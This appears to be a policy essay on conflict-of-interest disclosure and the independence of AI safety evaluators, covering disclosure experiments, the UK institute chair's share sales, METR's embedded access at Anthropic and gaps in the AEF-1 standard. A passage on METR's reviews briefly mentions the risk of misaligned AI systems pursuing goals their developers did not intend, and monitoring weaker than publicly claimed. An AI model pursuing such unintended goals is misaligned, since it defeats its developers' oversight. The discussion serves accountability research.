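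The dice experiments only weakly support the coin-jar finding about advisers' conduct. In Pittsburgh, 88% of advisers who disclosed recommended the worse die, compared with 77% of those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Most advisers gave bad advice even without disclosing, which left little room for disclosure to make it worse. Disclosure may have eased advisers' consciences, however. Advisers whose partner took die B could then pick either die for themselves, and 62% of those who had disclosed took the better one, compared with 33% of those who had not.

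Disclosure can create a different kind of pressure when people normally expect an adviser to be on their side. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, asked 112 people to imagine that a doctor was recommending a clinical trial. Half heard the doctor add that the drug's manufacturer would pay a referral fee. They trusted the doctor less than the others did (3.68 against 4.02 on a five-point scale) and worried more that refusing would look like an accusation of bias (3.13 against 2.41). They were about as likely as the others to say they would follow the advice, perhaps because the distrust and the worry cancelled out. In further experiments, the worry persisted whether the disclosure was voluntary or required by law, and whether the conflict was large or small. It was weaker when someone other than the doctor disclosed the conflict.

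### Doctors and drug-company money

Readers of a published report don't face this pressure, because the author isn't watching. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes a 2012 experiment in which Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues gave 269 American specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The trials varied in how rigorous they were. Some summaries said a large drug company had funded the trial, some said the US government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had, and some named no funder.

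The doctors recognised good methods and had more confidence in the more rigorous trials. But when trials were equally rigorous, they had less confidence in those funded by a drug company and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They even rated the methods of those trials as less rigorous, although the methods were the same.

They were not obviously wrong. Drug-company trials reach favourable conclusions more often than other trials, and readers cannot tell from a summary whether a company has held back unwelcome data. Readers who cannot check for hidden faults may reasonably assume that they are more likely where someone had a reason to hide them. But readers cannot tell from a funding line how much to mark down a particular trial. Three of the nine researchers had received payments from drug companies or the industry's trade association, but this does not seem to have softened their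 conclusions.

Not every experiment has replicated this result. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* describes a similar experiment with Dutch psychiatrists and an invented antipsychotic drug. Disclosing industry funding did not change how credible or relevant they found the trial, although they were generally critical of the industry. They were more sceptical of positive results, regardless of who had funded the trial. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial among general practitioners, found no evidence that either kind of disclosure had a large effect on their confidence in the conclusions.

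One possible reason for the difference is that Kesselheim's doctors knew what the researchers were testing. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out that the doctors had been told the trials were imaginary and the study was about funding. They may have shown the scepticism they thought a good doctor should show. Doctors reading a journal after a long day might skip the funding line.

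### When disclosure raises trust

Disclosure can also make a speaker look well informed. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that a disclosure could increase readers' trust in a blogger's expertise and make the post more persuasive. Payment from a company can suggest that the blogger has expertise worth paying for. The effect shrank when readers thought carefully about what the disclosure meant.

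Candour can have a similar effect. Cain cites research in which managers who volunteered bad news about future earnings seemed more credible, at least for a short time. Those managers were admitting something against their own interests, however, while a former spy who mentions GCHQ on a staff page may be displaying a qualification. In AI safety, a state tie is often both a possible source of bias and a reason to think someone knows the subject. An evaluator that discloses its security links might therefore impress many readers, which would help its reputation but would not protect anyone from a biased report.

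### Labels for state media

The closest experiments on disclosing state ties concern broadcasters. In *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, Nassetta and Gross (2020) tested YouTube's notice that the Russian government funds the channel RT. They recruited Americans online and analysed answers from 580 people in April 2020 and 1,275 that July. Participants watched either an unrelated video about birdwatching or an RT clip. The RT clip had no notice, YouTube's notice underneath, or the same words inside the video before and after the clip.

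The clip used in July accused leading American news organisations of inventing stories about Russian interference. People who saw it without a notice trusted mainstream news about 5% less than those who had watched the bird video. YouTube's notice partly offset this effect, and the notice inside the video eliminated it.

The notice worked only if people noticed it. In April YouTube displayed it in pale grey, and 36% of people shown it knew afterwards that the Russian state funded RT, no more than among people shown no notice. By July YouTube had changed the box to blue, and the figure rose to 51%. Among people shown the notice inside the video, it was 64%. The experiment's one technical weakness was that people shown YouTube's notice watched on the site itself, with other videos recommended alongside, while everyone else watched inside the survey.

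A later experiment found that tagging an outlet as state media had no effect. Betzer, Booth, Cappio and colleagues (2025), in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, showed 2,555 Americans 16 posts in the style of Twitter. Some people saw a small grey tag that identified one outlet as Chinese, Serbian or simply "state-affiliated media". On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the accuracy of that outlet's false claims at 1.92 without tags and 1.96 with them. Trust in the outlet did not fall measurably either. A label marking the claim itself as false reduced the accuracy rating to 1.73.

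Most people had missed the tags. Between 15% and 31% correctly remembered them, depending on the version, compared with 52% for the label on false claims. But some people may have taken the tag as a recommendation. A third of the sample said they had at least moderate trust in state-affiliated media, and in this group the Chinese and Serbian tags raised belief in false claims by about 0.12 points. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result is tentative and needs follow-up.

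Betzer and colleagues also summarise two studies that help to explain the disagreement, because in both the effect of a label depended on the country. Moravec and co-authors found that labels on Facebook reduced engagement with state media when users noticed the labels, and worked better for a country that users disliked. In an unpublished study, Tao and Horiuchi found that labels for authoritarian states made no difference to how accurate posts seemed, while labels for democracies made posts seem more accurate. If that holds for other kinds of organisation, the words "part of the British government" could make readers more likely to believe AISI's reports.

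Companies don't apply state labels evenly, which may affect trust. Labels are also poor evidence about independence when critics can apply them only to their opponents. Twitter's policy covered outlets from all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, but Bradshaw and colleagues found that in practice the company labelled only Russian and Chinese ones. In April 2023 Twitter gave the same label to NPR, an American public radio network, which left the platform in protest. Twitter then dropped such labels.

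### Military and government funding of research

No published experiment seems to have shown people the same research and varied only whether an army or an intelligence agency had paid for it. The closest evidence on government money is Kesselheim's study in NEJM, which compared doctors' confidence in research under three kinds of funding statement. Confidence was highest when the statement named NIH, so a state tie raised trust, at least among doctors and for a health agency.

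For defence, the only evidence is a correlation. The Debrief's *Trust in Science* reports a survey in which people who thought scientists focused too much on military technology tended to trust scientists less. Military work might lower trust, but it is equally possible that people who already distrust scientists suspect them of working on weapons, and a survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

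Experiments on private money offer slightly more direct evidence. Kimin Eom, a researcher at the Australian National University, reports from an American study that information about scientists' financial motives lowers trust in science. But soldiers and spies are not motivated mainly by money, and people may judge loyalty to a country quite differently from greed.

### Disclosures about AI

Recent experiments on disclosure and AI have mostly tested what happens when authors disclose that they used AI, rather than when they disclose conflicts of interest. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments and found that disclosing AI use lowered trust in people and organisations. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), the experiments had more than 3,000 participants, and trust fell whether or not people already suspected that the author had used AI.

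According to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), Akpinar and colleagues found that, by contrast, a statement about AI increased the trustworthiness of summaries of scientific research. Readers who saw no statement speculated about who had written the text, and a statement settled the question. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) mentions another study of news articles in which trust fell less when the writers also listed their sources.

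Using AI to write is not a conflict of interest, so these experiments provide little evidence about how readers would react to an evaluator's funding from a defence ministry. They do suggest two hypotheses to test. Disclosure may reduce trust less when rumours are already circulating, as they usually are for AI safety organisations that journalists have investigated. It may also do less damage when readers are given something they can check, such as the test results.

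### How far the results carry over to AI evaluators

The coin-jar advisers knew exactly which answer would earn them money, and how much. An evaluator's incentives are vaguer. METR's donors do not pay it according to its verdicts, and AISI's budget does not rise by a fixed sum each time it clears a model. Deliberate exaggeration is therefore probably rarer among evaluators than among the student advisers, who were playing for $5.50.

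On the other hand, an evaluator has at least as much room for a mistake that looks honest. For example, two competent teams could disagree about when to stop looking for a dangerous ability. Conditions that helped in other experiments, such as quick feedback and certain punishment, are mostly missing. Outsiders may also be unable to repeat the test, because developers control access to their models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe a model without the developer's agreement risk losing access or facing legal threats. The coin-jar finding about conduct may therefore apply to evaluators, although nobody has shown that an evaluator's reports became more lenient after it disclosed a tie.

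The dice results apply least to the public, who read about a safety test on a screen and can ignore it without offending anyone. They apply more to private meetings, where an official who hears an evaluator say "this company gives us free access" may find it awkward to ask whether the access affected the report. Disclosing the access in a document that someone else sends beforehand would avoid most of this awkwardness.

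The doctors in Kesselheim's study are the best comparison for expert readers of evaluation reports, since they were judging technical work from a short summary. But they knew which way a drug company would be biased. Someone who learns that a former GCHQ official runs a testing institute cannot tell whether its findings are likely to be too mild or too alarming. Intelligence agencies may want a model to look safe because they use it, or dangerous because they would like more control over it. The coin-jar estimators could lower their guesses, but a reader of the institute's report can only become less certain, without knowing which way to adjust. That reader may trust a sound report less and be no better protected against a bad one.

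The state-media experiments are most useful as evidence of whether people notice a disclosure. If half the audience misses a notice under a video, very few people will find a conflict-of-interest statement at the back of a long PDF. The experiments are weaker evidence of how much suspicion a disclosure causes, because RT is a propaganda outlet of a hostile state, and American or British readers will not see a domestic safety institute the same way. None of the experiments followed people for long, and an organisation's reputation builds up over years.

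### An experiment that would test it directly

A direct test would give everyone the same one-page report on an invented AI model by an invented evaluator, and change only the line about the evaluator's ties. Six versions would cover most of the current arguments:

- no statement at all
- a statement that the evaluator has no relevant ties
- a grant from a private foundation
- free access from the company that made the model
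- a grant from a defence ministry
- a grant from an intelligence agency

Half the reports in each version would find the model safe and half would find it dangerous. This would show whether readers discount all findings from an evaluator with ties or only the convenient ones. It would also help to disclose the tie to some readers in a newspaper article and to others in the evaluator's own words. If trust falls much further when a journalist reveals the tie, evaluators would have a practical reason to disclose it early.

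The researchers would need separate questions about trust in the evaluator and belief in the finding, plus a measure that gives the reader a small stake, such as a bet on whether a second team would confirm the result. They should also ask at the end whether people noticed the disclosure, but count everyone in the main result, because in real life many readers won't notice. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment on public preferences about AI rules, has questions about confidence in government and technology companies that they could reuse. Its researchers asked them after the experiment, but asking them beforehand would be safer because the report could not affect the answers.

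Betzer's study had about 500 people per version and a margin of error of about 0.07 points on a four-point scale for each tag, so 3,000 people would be enough to detect fairly small effects of the six statements. Testing with the same precision whether a military tie affects Democrats and Republicans differently would take about 12,000. Each party makes up roughly half the sample, which multiplies the margin of error for each by √2, and subtracting one party's result from the other's multiplies it by √2 again. The margin is then twice as wide, and since it shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, halving it takes four times as many people.

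Studying how evaluators themselves behave would take a different experiment. Researchers could hire experienced testers to examine an AI model with a known number of deliberately planted faults, which would serve the same purpose as the coins in the jar. Some testers would earn a bonus if readers concluded that the model was safe, and only some readers would know about the bonus. If testers reported fewer faults when readers knew, the coin-jar effect would apply to AI evaluation too, but if they reported more, disclosure would have improved their work.

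The organisers would have to be careful about their own ties. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers report all support in money or in kind, including free use of an AI company's models, and flag it clearly when that company's products are being tested. An experiment on whether people should trust evaluators with military funding would also be much more credible without funding from a defence ministry.

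## Conflict-of-interest rules in practice, and the dispute over METR

Disclosing a conflict of interest is easy, but experiments suggest that it can backfire. Organisations also have stronger remedies, from keeping one person out of a decision to letting an outsider choose the evaluator. Most of the rules AI evaluators have written for themselves cover company money but often leave out ties to a state.

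### Six remedies

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Secrecy about the tie | The tie itself |
| Recusal | One person's say in one decision | That person's informal influence, and any conflict that colleagues share |
| Waiting period | A direct move from one side to the other | Old loyalties, and hopes of going back |
| Divestment | A financial stake in the result | Friendships, family ties and beliefs |
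| Funding ban | Fear of losing a particular sponsor's money | Free goods, money that arrives through a third party, and dependence on other sponsors |
| Outside appointment | The tested company's power to choose and dismiss its tester | Dependence on whoever makes the appointment |

The remedies are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, but how well each one works depends on the kind of tie. Selling shares completely removes a financial stake but does nothing about a marriage or a career at GCHQ, where recusal helps more.

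Governments use waiting periods between jobs to make it harder for officials to do favours for their next employer or bring it fresh inside knowledge. But nobody knows how many months these periods must last for loyalty to fade.

A funding ban can lead an evaluator to rely on donors who have conflicts of interest of their own, because much of the philanthropy available for AI safety comes from people who have also invested in AI companies.

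### Ian Hogarth's shares

Ian Hogarth became chair of Britain's institute in June 2023, when it was still the Foundation Model Taskforce. He owned stakes in several companies whose models the taskforce might examine.

In Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, the journalism non-profit The Citizens argued that year that private interests might unduly influence the new body. Most of its criticism concerned people other than Hogarth. Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the advisory board, had co-founded an investment firm whose backers included two founders of DeepMind. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and the department did not respond to a question about whether he still had a financial interest in it. On Hogarth, the article only quoted the government's statement that he was responsible for dealing with any actual, potential or perceived conflicts,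 and did not explain how he would do so.

The department has since published the arrangements in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, which it last updated in February 2025. Hogarth agreed them with the department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant:

1. They identified four investments directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI.
2. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, another AI company, though the department considered it out of scope.
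3. He arranged to receive no personal financial gain from his shares in Stability AI.
4. The sale price was the value of the shares in June 2023, when he became chair, whatever they were worth on the day of the sale.
5. He recuses himself from purchasing decisions that involve companies in which he has a financial interest.
6. He does not pass on non-public information from the institute to his outside interests.

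The fixed price matters because private shares can take months to sell. If Hogarth's shares had been worth £100,000 when he took the job and £150,000 when he found a buyer, he would have received £100,000. Had he been selling at the market price, he would have spent those months running a body whose announcements could make him richer. Under the department's wording, he would not have lost money if the shares had fallen either, so he had no financial reason to delay bad news about a company.

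Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm. He stays out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope, which reduces the risk that he will use what he learns in government to choose investments. This restriction does not cover funds in which he is a minority passive investor, so he may still have a small indirect interest in some of these companies.

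Hogarth declared other investments to the permanent secretary, but the department does not name them because it decided that they were unrelated to the institute's work. It treats his spouse's investments the same way. Outsiders have to trust the department's judgement of what is related, which can change as the institute's work changes. The institute took on new work on crime in the month the register was last updated. The register also omits the size of the stakes Hogarth sold and the names of the buyers.

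Even with these gaps, it is a thorough remedy for a financial conflict. Selling to a third party at the June 2023 value also probably cost Hogarth a great deal, given what Anthropic is now worth. But financial interests are the easiest to give up. Adam Beaumont, the GCHQ official who later ran the institute for a time, could not have used a sale to remove any conflict arising from his years at the agency.

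The register also covers only the chair, whereas The Citizens was mainly worried about his colleagues. The taskforce promised in its first progress report that all members would follow the department's normal conflict-of-interest policy and the usual rules on jobs taken after leaving. The department did not respond when The Citizens asked what that meant in practice.

### METR moves into Anthropic's offices

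In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that leading AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He named METR as an example and compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

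The arrangement began the following month, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive information but cannot veto its conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

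There is a good case for this kind of access. Auditors in established industries see a great deal of non-public information, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) identifies the lack of such access as a weakness of even the best outside assessments of AI. An evaluator who sees only the finished model has to rely on the company's account of how it trained the model and what went wrong in the process. The drawback is that evaluators who work in a company's offices will get to know its staff and may want to be invited back.

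Critics argued that METR and Anthropic were already too close. Before the arrangement started, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not.

Gyges thinks the most serious objection concerns social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts people from AI companies. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself by the same standard.

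The comparison with accountants is fair as far as friendships go, but a company normally pays its auditors, and METR takes no money from Anthropic. Gyges also calls Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors a "malicious lie" meant to sabotage regulation, but offers no evidence of that motive. Amodei's comparison is poor, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, but he could have made it in good faith.

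METR's funding is harder to assess. METR split off from the Alignment Research Center, which Coefficient Giving funded under its old name. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who used to run it, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving. But METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits there is no proof.

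The RAND money could soften METR's verdict on Anthropic only if METR feared that criticism would displease Coefficient Giving, and that Coefficient Giving would then get RAND to act on its displeasure. That influence would be very indirect, and Coefficient Giving might well welcome the criticism, since it funds AI safety work out of worry about AI. The marriage and the shared history are better reasons for concern, because they connect METR's former backers directly to Anthropic's leadership and would remain even if METR changed donors.

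Gyges also objects to the free tokens that METR accepts from AI companies, which Gyges thinks are worth millions of dollars. A token is a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and AI companies charge customers by the token. METR confirms that it receives a significant amount of free tokens and uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Tokens for testing a company's own model are like a car that a manufacturer lends for a crash test, but tokens for METR's other work look more like a donation.

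METR's small size creates a problem separate from conflicts of interest. It has about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic, so it has to choose what to examine. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it left out a subject for lack of time or out of tact.

Finally, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Gyges ranks this last, but it should be much higher. METR could replace a donor or take a conflicted employee off a project, but it would still need access, as would any other non-profit in its place. METR's right to publish gives it some protection, since Anthropic would look bad if it expelled its evaluators a week after a harsh report, though much less so if it quietly declined to renew the arrangement a year later.

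### METR's defence

METR refuses donations from frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, and from their employees, including donations that an employee asks someone else to make. The ban does not cover investors, and METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, a charity co-founded by the AI investor Eric Schmidt. Other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and The Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED.

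METR also discloses a lot. It promises to report any conflict it cannot remove when it assesses a company, and the best evidence for Gyges's social objection came from METR's own report. This is to its credit, though readers can't be sure that the public list is complete. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to tightly restricted, which apply to its funding and relationships with AI companies as well as to secret models. There are good reasons to keep a company's unreleased model secret, but it is less clear why a funding source should ever need the same protection.

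Another reply is that the field is small. Many people who can test the most advanced models learned the work at AI companies, or alongside people who have since joined them. Excluding everyone with a friend at Anthropic could leave a team that followed the rules but missed important faults in the models. This explains why METR has these ties, but they could still do harm.

METR has also been more modest about its role than some of its admirers. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not intended to claim "to have audited anything", or to be providing meaningful oversight. This partly answers Gyges's accusation that METR was complicit in Amodei's comparison because it did not correct it. However, the statement concerned informal pilot tests of older models, and METR now publishes risk assessments that people could reasonably mistake for audits.

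Gyges had wanted Anthropic to hire a real auditor with enforceable powers. A few days after the article appeared, Anthropic announced that it would also bring in and pay for evaluators from Accenture, a large consulting firm. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic therefore has an unpaid evaluator with friends on its staff and a paid one from outside. Using both is sensible because they are less likely to make the same mistake for the same reason.

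### What METR found

The best evidence about METR's independence is its published work on Anthropic. METR reviewed how the company's August risk report dealt with misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's *Updates* page dates the review to 20 October 2026, five days after Anthropic announced the new access.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July. But it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It described the risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public made METR more critical, because they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

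A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed on 5 November and dealt with the dangers of AI systems doing AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, and added that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion both times and criticised only the reasoning. A sceptic could argue that an evaluator that wanted to look independent without doing much damage might do the same. But the criticism was serious. While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR told investors that the company might have missed its own warning sign. An evaluator that was simply protecting Anthropic would have left out that criticism.

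The reviews also don't fit either group of critics' view of METR very well. Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic to restrain it, while some accounts in the wider backlash against AI safety groups accuse METR of exaggerating the dangers. METR concluded that the risk was low but that the report under review didn't prove it, which would be an odd conclusion for an evaluator biased in either direction.

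Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, however. Alongside the second review, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that evidence had been redacted and describe what was missing.

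This is better than silent censorship, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR's friendships would matter little if readers could see the evidence, but they matter more with each redaction.

### Three sets of rules

METR, the AI Evaluator Forum and Anthropic have each published rules on independence. Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. Transluce's *Governance* page dates the standard to 4 December 2025.

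METR's policy relies on a thought experiment, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed to the assessment. They then imagine publishing this and consider whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the result.

| | METR | AEF-1 | Anthropic |
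|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Would a reasonable outsider trust the work materially less? | Has the evaluator met listed conditions and disclosed potential conflicts? | Does the evaluator have the expertise and independence for the job? |
| Shares | A conflict if they would reduce a reasonable outsider's trust | The evaluator must disclose certain holdings | Evaluators should not own any in the company they test |
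| Money | METR accepts none from AI companies | A developer may pay, but not according to the result | Evaluators should not depend on the company financially |
| Control | Covered by the main test | The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances | Evaluators should not depend on the company operationally |
| Who applies it | METR | The evaluator | Anthropic |

The entry on payment under AEF-1 is based on SecureBio's account. SecureBio is a Forum member that tests models for biological dangers and helped write the standard. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, but never accepts funding that depends on the result. It publicly discloses the funding either way.

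Anthropic's rule on money is stricter in one respect, because a large fixed fee could make an evaluator dependent on a company even if the fee didn't vary with the verdict. The rule is also awkward for METR, which uses Anthropic's offices, equipment and tokens. An evaluator needs some of these to work inside a company, but METR also uses free tokens for its ordinary research, so a strict reader might doubt that it is operationally independent of the companies that supply them.

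METR's test is the broadest of the three. It can cover a friendship, a former job or a donor's investments without anyone having to anticipate each possibility. But METR staff have to imagine how a reasonable person would see colleagues whom the staff know and like. AEF-1's specific questions leave less room for wishful thinking, but an evaluator can answer them all correctly and still have a serious conflict, so the two approaches would work better together.

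In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum also published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with more than 100 signatories. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. They say AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, do other significant business with it, or pay it according to its findings. To protect evaluators from retaliation, they also want them to have funding that will continue if their findings are unflattering.

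Anthropic's terms for METR seem to fall short of the letter's standard for redactions. The signatories would allow redactions only for a limited time and for listed purposes, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November reports. Its stated reason, to avoid helping rival developers, might well count as protecting intellectual property, but the right would also have covered information that was merely embarrassing.

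### The loopholes

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher, objects to the whole system. In his first article, in late November 2026, he mapped the links between AI companies, billionaires, charities and the Forum's members. Investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities help start evaluators, and staff move between all three. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a body that works on AI standards. Hedley has been a policy adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at CSET and a programme director at Longview Philanthropy, which also supports METR. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if BP and Shell replaced the AI companies and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspectors.

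People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and wrote a second article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), about what it misses. The article was published on 3 December, so the Forum has had little time to answer in detail.

Bak-Coleman's article opens with an invented case. Andy and his sister Ann start an AI company with their father's money. Andy gives Ann his shares, leaves, and founds an evaluator with a grant from their father's charity. While he is testing the AI company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary, and new shares. Andy writes a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman says that none of the specific questions on AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

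The clearest gap concerns employment. Evaluators have to state whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the company last month can answer no, and so can someone who starts there next month. Scientific journals usually look further back. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Bak-Coleman gives three real cases:

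- One of the evaluators who assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks with the company about a job. The answer on simultaneous employment was still "No".
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to its official report on the GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. His former job does not appear on the report's AEF-1 checklist.

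None of this shows that anyone altered a finding. The first case is the most serious, because the prospect of a salary at Anthropic is worth more than most shareholdings. It also shows METR applying its broader policy, since Bak-Coleman found the case in METR's own disclosures. But disclosure was the weakest remedy available, and it would have been better to take the evaluator off the assessment when the talks began.

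The second gap is that AEF-1 forbids the company under test to control the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a rival to do so. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but a rival's influence could make a report too harsh, and a rule designed to prevent leniency might miss that. American heart-disease guidelines address this problem by letting experts with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations concerned.

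Bak-Coleman also criticises AEF-1's treatment of family and friends, of donors with undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and of the pressure created by wanting future access. He is right that an evaluator can pass the specific questions too easily. But AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, so Andy, if honest, would have to mention his sister. The loopholes matter most when an evaluator is careless or looking for an excuse.

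### A tester from an intelligence agency

All of Bak-Coleman's examples involve AI companies and their investors. A state tie puts the rules under a different strain.

Suppose a non-profit evaluator assigns an employee to test an AI model. The tester left an intelligence agency ten months ago, and the agency has bought the model. The tester owns no shares, has never worked for an AI company and is not looking for a job, but still meets former colleagues who use the model daily. In the table, each rule is assumed to apply to the tester.

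| Rule | Does it cover the tie? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 on control | No | The agency buys the model but does not make it |
| AEF-1 on employment | No | The tester has left the agency, which is not an AI company anyway |
| AEF-1's general duty to disclose | Perhaps | It depends on whether the evaluator thinks the old job is relevant |
| Anthropic on shares and dependence | No | The tester has no shares in the developer and does not rely on it |
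| The Forum's letter on ownership, business and payment | No | These conditions concern AI companies |
| The Forum's letter on disclosing and mitigating conflicts | Perhaps | The wording is general, and the evaluator has to apply it |
| The British code that applied to Hogarth | Probably | Board members must declare non-financial interests that others might perceive as a conflict |
| Hogarth's share sales and recusals | No | They concern financial interests |
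| METR's reasonable-person test | Probably | Many outsiders would trust the report less if they knew |

None of the specific rules about companies covers a tie to a former employer that is now the developer's customer. The general rules can cover it, but only if someone at the evaluator decides the tie is worth mentioning.

Under Bak-Coleman's remedy for the employment question, evaluators would have to declare any job with the developer or its competitors in the past 48 months. The tester could still answer no, because the agency is neither. The question has to cover both a longer period and more kinds of employer. The tester would have to answer yes if asked, for example, "In the past four years, has anyone working on this evaluation worked for a body that makes, buys, funds or regulates the model?"

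Even that question might fail, because the purchase could be secret. The tester might not know about it, or the law might forbid the tester to reveal it. The evaluator's managers would then have no reason to ask the tester to step aside. A safer rule would be to ask about any recent work for an intelligence agency or armed force, and to assume that a large agency uses every leading model.

METR's test is hard to apply to state ties because reasonable people disagree about them. In 2026, Republicans trusted intelligence agencies with technology considerably more than Democrats did, so METR would have to decide whose trust counts. The cautious approach is to treat a tie as a conflict if it would reduce the trust of a large minority.

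A tester can step aside once the evaluator knows about the tie. Recusal would not help if the agency had given the evaluator a large grant, and the company-specific clauses would not cover the grant either.

METR's funding from the AI Security Institute and the European AI Office is a tie of this kind. Neither body gives METR an evident reason to judge Anthropic leniently. The funding would matter more if METR reviewed the British institute's tests, or a model that the British government had just adopted. METR lists both sources on its website, which is more than any of the company-specific clauses require.

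The rules most likely omit state ties because the medical and financial rules that people know best deal mainly with firms that have something to sell. The Forum's letter concentrates on companies because it is about evaluators inside them. Its signatories include Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, and Ben Buchanan, the former White House adviser, but nothing suggests that people with security backgrounds kept state ties out of the rules.

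### Who chooses the evaluator

Every rule in the comparison leaves the important decisions to the evaluator or the company. Several proposals would give them to somebody else.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes an outside body to accredit and fund evaluators. The federation points out that safety claims now rest on tests by the companies themselves or by firms they select. Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start.

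A common fund would stop one company from punishing an evaluator by withholding payment. But evaluators would still depend on the industry's money. They might be much less willing to publish a finding that led legislators to restrict the whole industry than one that embarrassed a single company. The fund would need a board that the companies do not appoint.

Government appointment removes that dependence but creates another. *Secret loyalties in government AI*, from the Washington think tank Foundation for American Innovation, examines what happens when a government both evaluates models and buys them. A company whose sales depend on the evaluation has a reason to work out what officials want and supply it, even if nobody pressures it. The evaluation could then reward a model for agreeing with the administration. The invented tester's old agency would be in much the same position if it helped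 to run the official tests.

A related article from the foundation therefore proposes an evaluator outside the executive branch, either in an existing congressional agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on technology. The evaluator would have legal power to test models that the government uses, and would report to Congress and, where possible, the public. This is the only one of these proposals aimed directly at state ties, because the evaluator would not answer to the agencies that use the models. However, members of Congress would control its budget, and they have interests of their own.

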